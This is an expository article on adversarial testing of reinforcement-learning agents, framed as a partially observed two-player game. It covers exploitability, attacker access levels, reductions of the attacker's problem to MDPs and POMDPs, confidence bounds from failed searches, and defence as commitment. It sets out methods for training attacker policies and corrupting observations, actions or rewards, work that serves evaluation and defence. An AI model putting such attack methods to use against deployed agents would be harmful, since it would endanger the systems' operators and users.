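# Searching for failures in learned agents as a two-player game with partial information

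## What it means to test an agent with an opponent

Adversarial testing is a way to look for failures in a learned agent. In one form, the tester trains a second agent in the same world as the first and rewards it whenever the first fails. The mathematics comes from game theory and the training methods from reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried the idea on simulated robots, Go programs, vehicle controllers and language models.

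Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran a test of this kind with two humanoid robots facing each other in a physics simulator. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't. The runner had learned by playing repeatedly against old versions of a blocker. Gleave and colleagues then stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker won 86% of rounds without ever standing up.

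An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing them. For these robots, the policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into the odds of each possible movement. The state is the complete description of the world at one moment, including where every joint of both bodies is, how fast it is moving and what it is touching. An episode is one round, from the starting positions to a win or the time limit. Reward is a number that the tester attaches to what happens, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its reward. The blocker got a positive reward at the end of an episode it won and a negative one otherwise. This reward didn't require it to block in any recognisable sense, so training could produce any behaviour that stopped the runner.

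The runner is the target of the test (many papers call it the victim) and the blocker is the attacker.

### The game and its score

The formal object behind such a test is a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. With $\alpha$ for the attacker and $\nu$ for the target, its parts are:

- a set of states $S$, with a distribution $\mu$ over starting states;
- two action sets, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$;
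- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, which gives the odds of each next state once both players have acted;
- two reward functions, $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$;
- a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions, and not on how the players got there. If the attacker follows policy $\pi_\alpha$ and the target follows $\pi_\nu$, the attacker's expected score is

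$$V(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t, a_{\alpha,t}, a_{\nu,t}, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The game is zero-sum when $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Most of the theory assumes this. The assumption is also useful to testers, because in a zero-sum game a loss beyond what optimal play would concede is a defect in the loser's policy. In a partly cooperative activity such as driving, as Gleave and colleagues point out, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A driver who is willing to wreck his own car can hit a faultless driver, and the tester learns little about the faultless driver from the crash.

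Three definitions make that precise. A best response to the target is an attacker's policy that scores highest against it, that is, one that reaches $\max_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$. The minimax value is the attacker's expected score when both sides play optimally:

$$v^* = \min_{\pi_\nu} \max_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

And the exploitability of the target is the gap between the two:

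$$e(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Optimal play is to pick each sign a third of the time, and the minimax value is 0. If the target instead plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter, the best response is always to play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. This scores 0.25 per round on average, so the target's exploitability is 0.25.

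In a large game, nobody can compute the best response. A trained attacker does at most as well, so its score minus the minimax value is a lower bound on exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) substitutes a trained attacker for the best response and averages this difference over the players. With a policy for each side, the two minimax values cancel, which avoids having to find the minimax value, a problem that is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy.

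Timbers and colleagues also noticed that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They therefore suggest considering how hard the exploit was to learn as well, for instance by measuring how much training the attacker needed. The runner and a robot that falls over by itself may both lose most of their rounds, but only the runner needs a specially trained opponent to lose that often.

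### How an attacker can act

The blocker is another player in the world. It has a body, makes moves that any opponent could make, and affects the runner's network only through what the runner senses of that body. Gleave and colleagues chose this set-up because it is realistic. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

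An attacker can also disturb the environment itself. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes this as changing the transition rule so that the target's actions no longer have their usual effect. In its driving examples, the car steers at a slightly different angle from the one its policy chose, or the surrounding cars change speed halfway through a lane change.

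The attacker can instead alter what the target observes, without changing the world, by corrupting a sensor reading before it reaches the policy. Testers usually limit the size of the corruption, because an attacker who could replace the whole input could make almost any policy fail.

Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the target decides, whereas a disturbance of the environment changes the state directly, and everything afterwards follows from the changed state. The border between a disturbance and a second player is not always sharp. A neighbouring car is a disturbance if the tester's software sets its speed and a player if a trained policy drives it with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, but the target may not be able to tell which it is facing.

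Schott and colleagues warn that training an agent against too large a set of permitted alterations pushes it toward a useless policy that picks every action with equal probability. The choice of set also matters in testing, because a failure under alterations that could never occur is a weak reason to change the agent.

### What is hidden, and from whom

So far we have assumed that the attacker chooses its moves based on the full state, as in many papers' formulas. Real attackers seldom see the full state. Even in the robot game, each player senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints but only the position of its opponent's, so the blocker doesn't directly sense how hard the runner's foot is pressing on the ground.

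Four things can be hidden from an attacker, and they come apart.

An attacker may not know the full state of the world, which in poker includes the other player's cards. It also may not know what the target observes. In Laser Tag, a grid game that Czempin and Gleave used to test agents in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An attacker might know where the target is but not whether the target can see the attacker.

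The target also has an internal state, which consists of its network's current activations and any memory it has. Gleave and colleagues attacked robots in a soccer shootout and in sumo that had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Two such robots in identical positions may act differently because of what happened earlier, and the visible scene may not show why.

The last kind of information is the policy, the rule that determines what the target would do in any situation, including those that never arise in the test. A poker attacker can know the policy without knowing the state. Timbers and colleagues gave their search the opponent's policy but not the opponent's cards, and the search used the policy to calculate how probable each hand was, given the betting. They did not let it search with the real cards, because the resulting player would use information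 that a best response is not allowed to have.

The definition of a best response takes a maximum over the policies the attacker could actually follow, and those policies can depend only on what the attacker sees. If it sees more during play, the best achievable score rises or stays the same. Knowing the weights of a fixed target doesn't raise that score, because the weights don't vary from one episode to the next, but it may make a good attack much easier to find.

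The target can also lack information. Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner, whose input always gave the same position for the blocker, whatever the blocker did. Simple Push, another of Czempin and Gleave's games, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one counts. The other player, the aggressor, has to guess from the defender's movements, so a defender trained to attack the aggressor could move in ways that mislead it. Czempin and Gleave conjecture that this is why their attacks worked better when the attacker played the defender.

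### Black, grey and white boxes

Security researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as black-box, grey-box or white-box. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, makes knowledge one of the headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a slide presentation by Vassilev lists these three categories under it. For agents, the categories can be defined by the attacker's access to the target. With black-box access, the attacker can only play against the target and see its behaviour or the outcome. With grey-box access, it can also feed the target inputs of its choice and read the outputs, but not the weights. With white-box access, it can read the weights or the internal activations.

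Papers disagree on what "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" mean. The clearest disagreement is between two papers that share an author. The 2019 robot paper uses "black-box" for training against a fixed target with secret weights, while Czempin and Gleave call this "grey-box". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) uses "gray-box" only for an attacker that can run the target's network on arbitrary inputs. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) does the same, adding that the attacker can't compute gradients through the network (the derivatives that show how a small change of input would change the output). *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) uses "white-box" for any attacker that receives internal information from the target at each step, even if that is only the odds of the target's next action and its own estimate of how well it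 is doing.

| Work | What the attacker can do | Word in the paper | On the scale above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Play against a fixed target and see its actions | black-box | black-box |
| Czempin and Gleave | Train against a fixed target without its weights | grey-box | black-box |
| *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* | Run the target's network on any input | gray-box | grey-box |
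| Casper and colleagues | Read action odds and value estimate, activations, or all of these | white-box | close to grey-box without activations, white-box with them |
| Schott and colleagues | Probe the target with inputs and study its outputs | black-box | grey-box |

So a sentence such as "the target withstood black-box attack" means little until one knows what the attacker was able to query.

Casper and colleagues argue that testers should give the attacker a lot of access to the agent. Developers can usually inspect the inside of their own system while outside attackers can't, so a test that uses this advantage may find flaws before anyone else does. This is a good argument when the aim is to repair the agent. But a test with a privileged attacker will overestimate what a stranger could do, so a tester who wants to measure that danger needs a second attacker with only the stranger's view.

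### Why random trials are not enough

Testing an agent with an opponent is more trouble than running it many times and counting the failures, but rare failures seldom turn up in ordinary runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that to be confident an agent fails less often than once in $1/\epsilon$ episodes, a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes. If a carmaker can tolerate one accident in 100 million miles, it has to drive at least 100 million miles to check.

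They showed the problem in simulation with a humanoid that had to stay upright. After about 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester picking starting poses at random would need roughly 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took. When they tested 50 versions of the humanoid from random starting poses, 36 never fell, so the tester could not rank those 36.

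Uesato and colleagues' remedy was a simple adversary that chose the starting pose and did nothing afterwards, so it was not a second player. It relied on a predictor trained on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often and so supplied examples to learn from. In the median case, it found a fall in 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random trials. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is no help if the finished agent fails in ways that look nothing like its earlier failures. An opponent trained directly against the finished agent doesn't need the failures to be similar, but it has to get some reward by chance before it can learn anything.

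*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, similarly argues that red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, can uncover what ordinary use may not reveal. The paper also objects that testers may not apply the same pressure to every version of a model. A trained attacker partly addresses this, since the tester can repeat the training with the same budget against each new version.

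An adversary that searches for bad starting poses will make the agent fall far more often than it would in ordinary use, so the search doesn't directly measure the agent's failure rate. Uesato and colleagues could correct for this because they knew how often each pose occurs naturally. They weighted each result by the pose's natural probability divided by the probability with which the adversary chose it, so a fall from a pose chosen 100 times too often counted as a hundredth of a fall. The same correction isn't possible for the blocker unless someone knows how often a runner will meet an opponent like it.

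## The attacker's problem when the target is fixed

Once the target's policy is fixed, only the attacker still has decisions to make. The blocker can treat the runner as a part of the environment that reacts to its actions with fixed probabilities. The Markov game then becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), the one-player problem that most reinforcement learning methods address.

The assumption that the target is fixed is often realistic. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that sells groups of drones or legged robots and updates their policy every few months or years. An attacker who finds a weakness between two updates can use it against every customer.

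### Absorbing the target into the world

Suppose, with invented figures, that the runner steps left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A blocker lying to the left trips the runner half the time if it steps left and a tenth of the time if it steps right. The blocker can compare this move with others without predicting the step, because it only needs the overall probability of tripping the runner, which is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

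The general derivation repeats this calculation for every state and every move. In state $s$, the target picks action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$. For each such action, the game's own rule $T$ gives the odds of the next state. Weighting these odds by the target's probabilities and adding them up gives a transition rule in which the target's action no longer appears:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

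This is a proper transition rule. For each target action the odds in $T$ add up to 1, and the target's probabilities add up to 1 as well, so the weighted total is also 1. It depends only on the present state and the attacker's move, so the process is still Markov. The same averaging works for the reward:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\, R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

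For any attacker's policy, every sequence of states and attacker's moves is exactly as probable in the new problem as in the old game, and the expected reward at each step is the same. The expected score is therefore still $V(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$, and whatever policy maximises it in the MDP is a best response in the game. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected score that the attacker can get from state $s$ onwards, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

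$$V^*(s) = \max_{a_\alpha} \left[ R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that if the opponents respond only to the current state, some best response also depends only on the current state and does not randomise. Random play protects a player from an opponent who might learn to predict it, but a fixed target with no memory does not learn. This is why always playing paper was a best response to the rock-heavy player.

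Gleave and colleagues point out that after the reduction, a black-box attacker still doesn't know $T_\alpha$, even if it knows the simulator's physics perfectly, because the sum that defines $T_\alpha$ includes the target's secret policy. The attacker therefore can't solve the Bellman equation directly and has to learn by playing. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) starts from the same reduction but also has the attacker learn to imitate the target, and uses what it learns in the attacker's training.

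A similar reduction applies to attackers who are not players in the game. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who intervenes in the exchange between a target and its environment, and shows that for any fixed target this attacker also faces an MDP. Each step of the original problem becomes four steps in this "meta-MDP", so the attacker's rewards must be discounted less per step to match. The optimal score in the meta-MDP is the highest that any permitted attack can achieve against that target.

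### When the attacker sees only part of the world

Ma and colleagues note that an attacker may miss part of the state because of obstacles, noisy sensors, opponents out of sensor range, or rules that keep some information private, as in poker. The attacker then gets an observation $o$ instead of the state. An observation rule $O_\alpha(o \mid a_\alpha, s')$ gives the probability of each observation after move $a_\alpha$ has led to state $s'$. Adding this rule to the MDP makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

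The target may have an incomplete view as well. If it reacts only to its latest sensor reading $o_\nu$, one can average over the readings that a state might produce:

$$\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s) = \sum_{o_\nu} O_\nu(o_\nu \mid s)\, \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid o_\nu).$$

The derivation still holds as long as the noise in the target's sensors is unrelated to the noise in the attacker's. So imperfect sensing in the target doesn't by itself make the attacker's problem partially observed.

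An attacker that can't see the state should use everything it has seen and done so far, since an earlier glimpse may reveal something that the latest one doesn't. It can summarise this history in a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state. At the start, the belief is the distribution $\mu$ over starting states. After each move and observation, the attacker updates it by Bayes' rule:

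$$b'(s') = \frac{O_\alpha(o \mid a_\alpha, s') \sum_{s} T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a_\alpha)}.$$

The sum moves the old belief forward by one step, using the transition rule that contains the target. The factor in front of it then raises the probability of states that would make the new observation likely and lowers the others. The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

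In a standard POMDP, the attacker loses nothing by keeping the belief and forgetting the history, a result that Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits to Åström's work of 1965. (Hauskrecht notes an exception for models in which observations or actions arrive with a delay.) Beliefs can therefore play the part of states, and the Bellman equation becomes

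$$V^*(b) = \max_{a_\alpha} \left[ \sum_s b(s)\, R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a_\alpha)\, V^*(b_{a_\alpha, o}) \right],$$

where $b_{a_\alpha, o}$ is the belief after the update. An optimal attacker may make a move that gains nothing at once, just to see how the target reacts, because a sharper belief is worth more later.

This update also depends on the target's policy, which was available to the poker search of Timbers and colleagues. A black-box attacker doesn't have that policy and usually has to rely on a memory learned in training, such as a recurrent network. According to *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), an agent can act on such a memory without loss if the memory is an information state, which roughly means that it supports the same predictions as the whole history. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The attackers in Ma and colleagues' formal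 model choose their moves from the current observation alone, so they may do worse than an attacker that has the same observations and a memory.

This analysis assumes one attacker. If a team attacks and each member has its own observations, as in Ma and colleagues' games, fixing the target still removes it as a player, but the attackers have to coordinate without a common belief. The problem is then a partially observable stochastic game among the attackers.

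### A target with a memory

So far the target's odds have depended only on the current state or on the target's latest view of it. Suppose instead that a guard robot watches one of two doors and switches doors every round. It returns to the middle of the room between rounds, so every round begins with the same scene. The attacker tries a door, wins if it is unwatched, and then sees which door the guard had chosen. An attacker that always tries the left door wins every other round, and one that chooses at random wins half the rounds on average. An attacker that remembers the previous round wins every round after the first. The first two attackers can see the whole room, but they also need the guard's memory of which door it watched last.

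To put this in symbols, let $m$ be the contents of the target's memory. The target acts with odds $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s, m)$ and then updates its memory by some rule $m' = f(m, a_\nu, s')$. The transition rule for the pair of world state and memory is

$$\bar{T}(s', m' \mid s, m, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s, m)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\, \mathbf{1}[m' = f(m, a_\nu, s')],$$

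where the last factor is 1 if the new memory is the one that the rule produces, and 0 otherwise. The pair $(s, m)$ is Markov. The world state alone generally isn't, because the same $s$ with a different $m$ may lead to different odds for the next state. The attacker sees $s$ and not $m$, so it faces a POMDP whose hidden part lies inside the target, and its belief is a distribution over what the target might remember.

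*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives a general way to write one agent's best-response problem as a POMDP. It fixes the policies of all other agents and includes their complete histories of actions and observations in the hidden state. Those policies can depend on the histories in any way, so a policy can be a learning algorithm. In this sense, a target that learns during an episode and resets before the next is still a fixed target with a memory.

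The claim about an attacker with a perfect view of the world is an inference from their definition. Even if the attacker observes $s$ itself, the other agent's history is still hidden. The inference also applies to the robots from the soccer and sumo games, which had recurrent networks. Gleave and colleagues write their reduction with the target's action drawn from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. For a recurrent target, this gives an MDP only if $s$ includes the network's memory, which the attacker didn't observe. The wins they measured remain valid, but an attacker that reacts only to its current observation may fall short of the best response to such a target, however long it trains.

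How much the hidden memory hinders the attacker depends on whether the attacker can work out $m$ from what it has seen. Zhu and Lin study opponents that remember the last $K$ steps of a game in which everyone sees everything, including each other's moves. They prove that the attacker, which has also seen those steps, can play a best response by remembering them. A recurrent network may retain information from many more steps, but its memory is still a deterministic function of its inputs. An attacker with the weights and a full record of those inputs could run a copy of the network and know $m$ exactly. A black-box attacker may have the record, but has to learn from the target's behaviour how those inputs have affected its memory. No record the attacker keeps is enough to determine $m$ if the target has a private sensor, changes its memory at random, or remembers something from before the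 attacker arrived.

Zhu and Lin also consider a tournament in which the opponent secretly picks one of several fixed policies before each match and keeps to it. The choice works like a memory that never changes, so the attacker's problem is again a POMDP. Because every move the opponent makes is evidence about which policy it picked, they find that any fixed length of memory may be too short for a best response. This matters to a tester who trains a single attacker against several versions of a target, because a good attacker should begin by finding out which version it is facing.

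*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) models this problem as an MDP. It deals with a family of methods that build up a collection of policies by repeatedly fixing the opponents and training a best response to them. It acknowledges that a hidden choice of opponent formally creates a POMDP, but assumes that players remember everything and that the state already contains the relevant history. The two descriptions are consistent because, if the attacker has a full record of what it has seen and done, that record can serve as the state of an MDP, although this state grows with every step.

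The contents of the hidden state need to be chosen carefully. If $m$ is a compressed memory, the target may have used and then discarded an observation that was correlated with what the attacker saw. Oliehoek and colleagues warn that the transition rule and the observation rule may then no longer separate, so the model may need a single rule for both. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021), which studies agents with a finite number of memory settings, compares three versions of the extended state, one of which keeps the other agents' latest observations alongside the world state and their previous memory settings.

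### Two doors

Now the guard has no memory. In each round, independently of earlier rounds, it leaves one door unwatched, the left with probability 0.7 or the right with probability 0.3. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the guard's choice, and wins if it tries the unwatched door.

A blind attacker should always go left, which wins 0.70 of the rounds. Suppose instead that it gets one look, which points to the unwatched door with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2. If the look points left, the belief update gives

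$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.90.$$

If the look points right, the attacker's belief in the right door is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. In both cases the attacker should go where the look points, so it wins exactly when the look is correct, which happens with probability 0.80.

With two independent looks, the attacker goes right only if both point right. Two looks that point left contribute 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.448 to its chance of winning, and two that point right contribute 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192. If the looks disagree, they cancel out, so the attacker is back to its original odds and goes left, which contributes 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224. The total is 0.864, compared with 1 for an attacker that sees the doors.

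Even a perfect guard can watch only one door, so none of these scores measures how badly the guard plays. The best possible guard leaves each door unwatched half the time, whatever the attacker can see. The proof uses symmetry. A guard that favours the left door has a mirror image that favours the right door by the same amount, and the best attacker does equally well against both if it knows which one it faces. Choosing between them with a fair coin produces the 50/50 guard. An attacker that isn't told how the coin landed can't do better than one that is, so the 50/50 guard is at least as good as either.

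| What the attacker sees | Wins against the 70/30 guard | Wins against the 50/50 guard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One look | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two looks | 0.864 | 0.80 | 0.064 |
| The doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last column is the guard's exploitability by each kind of attacker. The rest of the score comes from what the attacker sees and from the fact that the guard can't be in two places. Exploitability doesn't rise with information. The one-look attacker beats the guard more often than the blind one does, but its wins don't depend on the guard's preference for one side, because a look that is right 80% of the time outweighs a 70/30 preference. With two looks, the preference matters only in the 32% of rounds where the looks disagree. In those rounds it raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, which gives the 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064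 in the table.

A tester who sees only the one-look attacker's 0.80 might retrain the guard and find that no amount of training lowers it. Putting up a curtain would help. Against the blind attacker, retraining could cut the losses from 0.70 to 0.50. In a real system the tester usually has only the first column of scores, since nobody knows how the best possible target would do.

### What the attacker's score proves

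The attacker that training produces, $\hat{\pi}$, is seldom the best one. Let $\Pi_{\text{see}}$ be the set of all policies that depend only on what the attacker sees and does, and let $\Pi_{\text{full}}$ be the set of policies that may also depend on the complete world state and the target's memory. Then

$$V(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\nu) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{see}}} V(\pi, \pi_\nu) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{full}}} V(\pi, \pi_\nu).$$

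The trained attacker is a member of $\Pi_{\text{see}}$, so its score can't exceed the maximum over that set. An attacker with extra information can ignore it, so every policy in $\Pi_{\text{see}}$ is also in $\Pi_{\text{full}}$. The maximum over $\Pi_{\text{full}}$ is therefore at least as large as the maximum over $\Pi_{\text{see}}$.

If a blind attacker in the door game learned always to go right, the chain would be 0.30 ≤ 0.70 ≤ 1.00. More or better training could close the first gap but not the second, which comes from the attacker's blindness. A tester who observes only the 0.30 can't tell how large either gap is.

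A successful attack therefore proves that the target is at least this vulnerable to an attacker with the same view or a better one. The proof holds however the attacker found its policy, as long as the score is measured properly. Gleave and colleagues counted wins over 1,000 games, so their 86% win rate has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. They also trained five attackers per target from different random seeds and reported the best. A tester who does this should measure the best attacker again on new games, since its first score was probably helped by luck.

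Proving an upper limit on a target's vulnerability is much harder, because the proof must cover every policy an attacker might follow. The right-hand side of the chain gives one way to do this. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the standard method: treat the state as visible, solve the resulting MDP, and use its value as an upper limit for the POMDP. If even an attacker who sees the full state could do little damage, the tester needn't worry about one who sees less.

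Such limits can be very loose. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game that resembles the two doors. The hidden state is one of two, with equal odds, and a correct guess scores 1. The player may also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. The player does best by guessing at once, for an expected score of 0.5. If the discount $\gamma$ is 0.95, pretending that the state becomes visible after one wait gives a limit of $\gamma$, or 0.95. Pretending instead that the player learns the state one step late lowers the limit to $0.8\gamma$, or 0.76, and a delay of two steps lowers it to $0.68\gamma^2$, about 0.61. All three limits are valid, but the tighter ones take more computation.

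They also require a complete model of the problem, including $T_\alpha$, and nobody has one in a solvable form for a neural network that controls a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their own method lacks formal guarantees, and add that methods with such guarantees are practical only in simple environments. Most testers therefore have only the lower bound.

### What a failed search shows

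Suppose the attacker has finished training, the tester freezes it, and the target survives 1,000 episodes against it without a failure. If the true failure rate against this attacker is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1 - p)^{1000}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000}.$$

With 95% confidence, the target fails against this attacker in less than about 0.3% of episodes. If the rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The same calculation gave the estimate for the humanoid that rarely falls.

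The result covers one attacker policy, one target, and one distribution of starting positions. Episodes from the attacker's training don't belong in the count, because the policy was still changing, although any failure found during training is still real. If neither the players nor the world has any randomness, a thousand episodes from the same starting position are the same episode repeated and count as only one trial. If the tester tries five attackers for 1,000 episodes each and wants to be 95% confident about all five at once, the limit for each rises to about 0.46%.

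Running more episodes would lower these figures, but it would not show how often the target fails against an attacker that the tester didn't try. A target might fail only after one particular sequence of ten moves, with eight options for each move. There are $8^{10}$ possible sequences, a little over a billion. An attacker that starts by moving at random will almost certainly never find the right one, so it gets no reward to learn from and is no more effective after training. The tester then runs 1,000 episodes without a failure and correctly concludes that this attacker makes the target fail less than 0.3% of the time, even though the best response makes it fail every time.

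In the chain, 0.3% is a limit on the left-hand side, and the worst case is further to the right. A tester who suspects that the attacker saw too little can give it the hidden state and retrain it. If failures now appear, the target had a weakness that the earlier search missed, though better training might have let the earlier attacker find it without the hidden state. If no failures appear, the tester has tried one more attacker but still hasn't ruled out failures among the billion sequences.

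## Theory of games in which the target also adapts

A developer who learns of an attack will usually retrain the target against it. The attacker's transition rule $T_\alpha$ contains the target's policy, so retraining changes the problem the attacker had solved. For example, a blind attacker that always goes left can exploit the guard that leaves the left door unwatched 70% of the time. When retrained against that attacker, the guard learns to watch the left door every time, and the next attacker goes right. Retraining against each new attacker can keep the guard switching between the doors forever.

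### Equilibrium and commitment

The cycle has a resting point called a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In this game's equilibrium, the guard and the attacker each pick a door by flipping a fair coin. In a finite zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the attacker the same score, the minimax value $v^*$.

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy first, and the other learns that policy and plays a best response. Testing a frozen target has this form, with the target as leader. In a zero-sum game, leading is no disadvantage as long as the leader may randomise. The 50/50 guard can publish its odds and still lose only half the rounds. But it has to hide the outcome of each coin toss, because an attacker that sees which door the guard has picked will win every round.

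If the game isn't zero-sum, whether one player commits first can change the scores. In an invented example, a server loses 1 point whenever it runs a security check. An attack on an unchecked server loses the server 10 points and earns the attacker 5, and an attack that meets a check loses the attacker 5. If both choose at the same time, the server checks half the time in equilibrium, the attacker attacks a tenth of the time, and the server loses 1 point on average. If the server publicly commits to checking 51% of the time, attacking loses points on average, so the attacker stays away and the server loses 0.51. At exactly 50%, the attacker would be indifferent between attacking and staying away, and if it attacked, the server would lose 5.5 on average.

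*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* defines the best defence as a commitment of this kind, and has the attacker break ties in the way that is worst for the target:

$$\pi_\nu^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_\nu} \; \min_{\pi_\alpha \in BR(\pi_\nu)} V_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu).$$

$BR(\pi_\nu)$ is the set of the attacker's best responses, and $V_\nu$ is the target's expected score. The paper justifies this definition by arguing that a defence against one known attack leads attackers to try another. An attacker could even lie about its method to trick the target into adopting a policy that suits the attacker.

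An opponent that adapts need not play an equilibrium, though. Level-k models start from a simple baseline policy, train a best response to it, then a best response to that, and so on, and treat a real opponent as playing one of these policies. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, study a player that has one trained response per level and doesn't know which level it faces. They point out that the response to the most likely level may be the wrong choice. Suppose that level has probability 0.6, and the response to it scores 1 against that level but −5 against the only alternative. It averages −1.4, so a cautious response that scores 0.5 against both is better. In their simulated chases, a response selector trained on the score itself beat selectors trained to identify the opponent.

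### Attack is easy and defence is hard

At each step, the attacker in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* can change the true state, then the observation sent to the target, then the action the target sends back, and finally the reward. Each change must come from a permitted set, such as images that look like the real one.

Against a fixed target, the state of the attacker's meta-MDP grows during each step from $s$ to $(s,o)$, then $(s,o,a)$, then $(s,o,a,r)$. After the target receives the reward, the attacker can forget these values and start again from the next state. The number of meta-states is at most about the product of the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. This is polynomial in the size of the original problem, so standard planning methods find an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker that doesn't know the environment or the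 target's policy can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples. If the attacker can alter rewards, both results require the rewards to take finitely many values.

The attacker does not need to randomise. It sees which action the target drew before altering it, so it can choose the best of the permitted alterations. Randomising would only mix the best alteration with others that are no better. The target's own randomness gives it no protection against an opponent that moves after seeing the result.

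The paper turns the attack problem into a defence problem by letting the target choose its action freely on its turn. The result is a partially observable turn-based stochastic game, because the players alternate and the attacker sees everything while the target sees only an observation that may be false. The target's best policy generally depends on its history, and so does the best attack on it.

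The difficulty disappears if the environment is fully observable and the attacker can't falsify observations, because then nobody lacks information. Consider an attacker that can only alter actions, in a zero-sum game with a fixed number of steps. The target can work backwards from the last step:

$$V_h(s) = \max_{a} \min_{a^\dagger \in B(s,a)} \left[ r_h(s, a^\dagger) + \sum_{s'} T_h(s' \mid s, a^\dagger)\, V_{h+1}(s') \right].$$

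For each action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, the target finds the permitted replacement $a^\dagger$ that would hurt it most, then picks the action whose worst replacement does the least harm. Every maximum and minimum runs over a short list, so the computation takes polynomial time. With a finite horizon, the method extends to state and reward attacks and to attackers with their own aims. The paper proves that, with an infinite horizon, a defence can be computed in polynomial time and learned from polynomially many samples if the attacker's aim is directly opposed to the target's.

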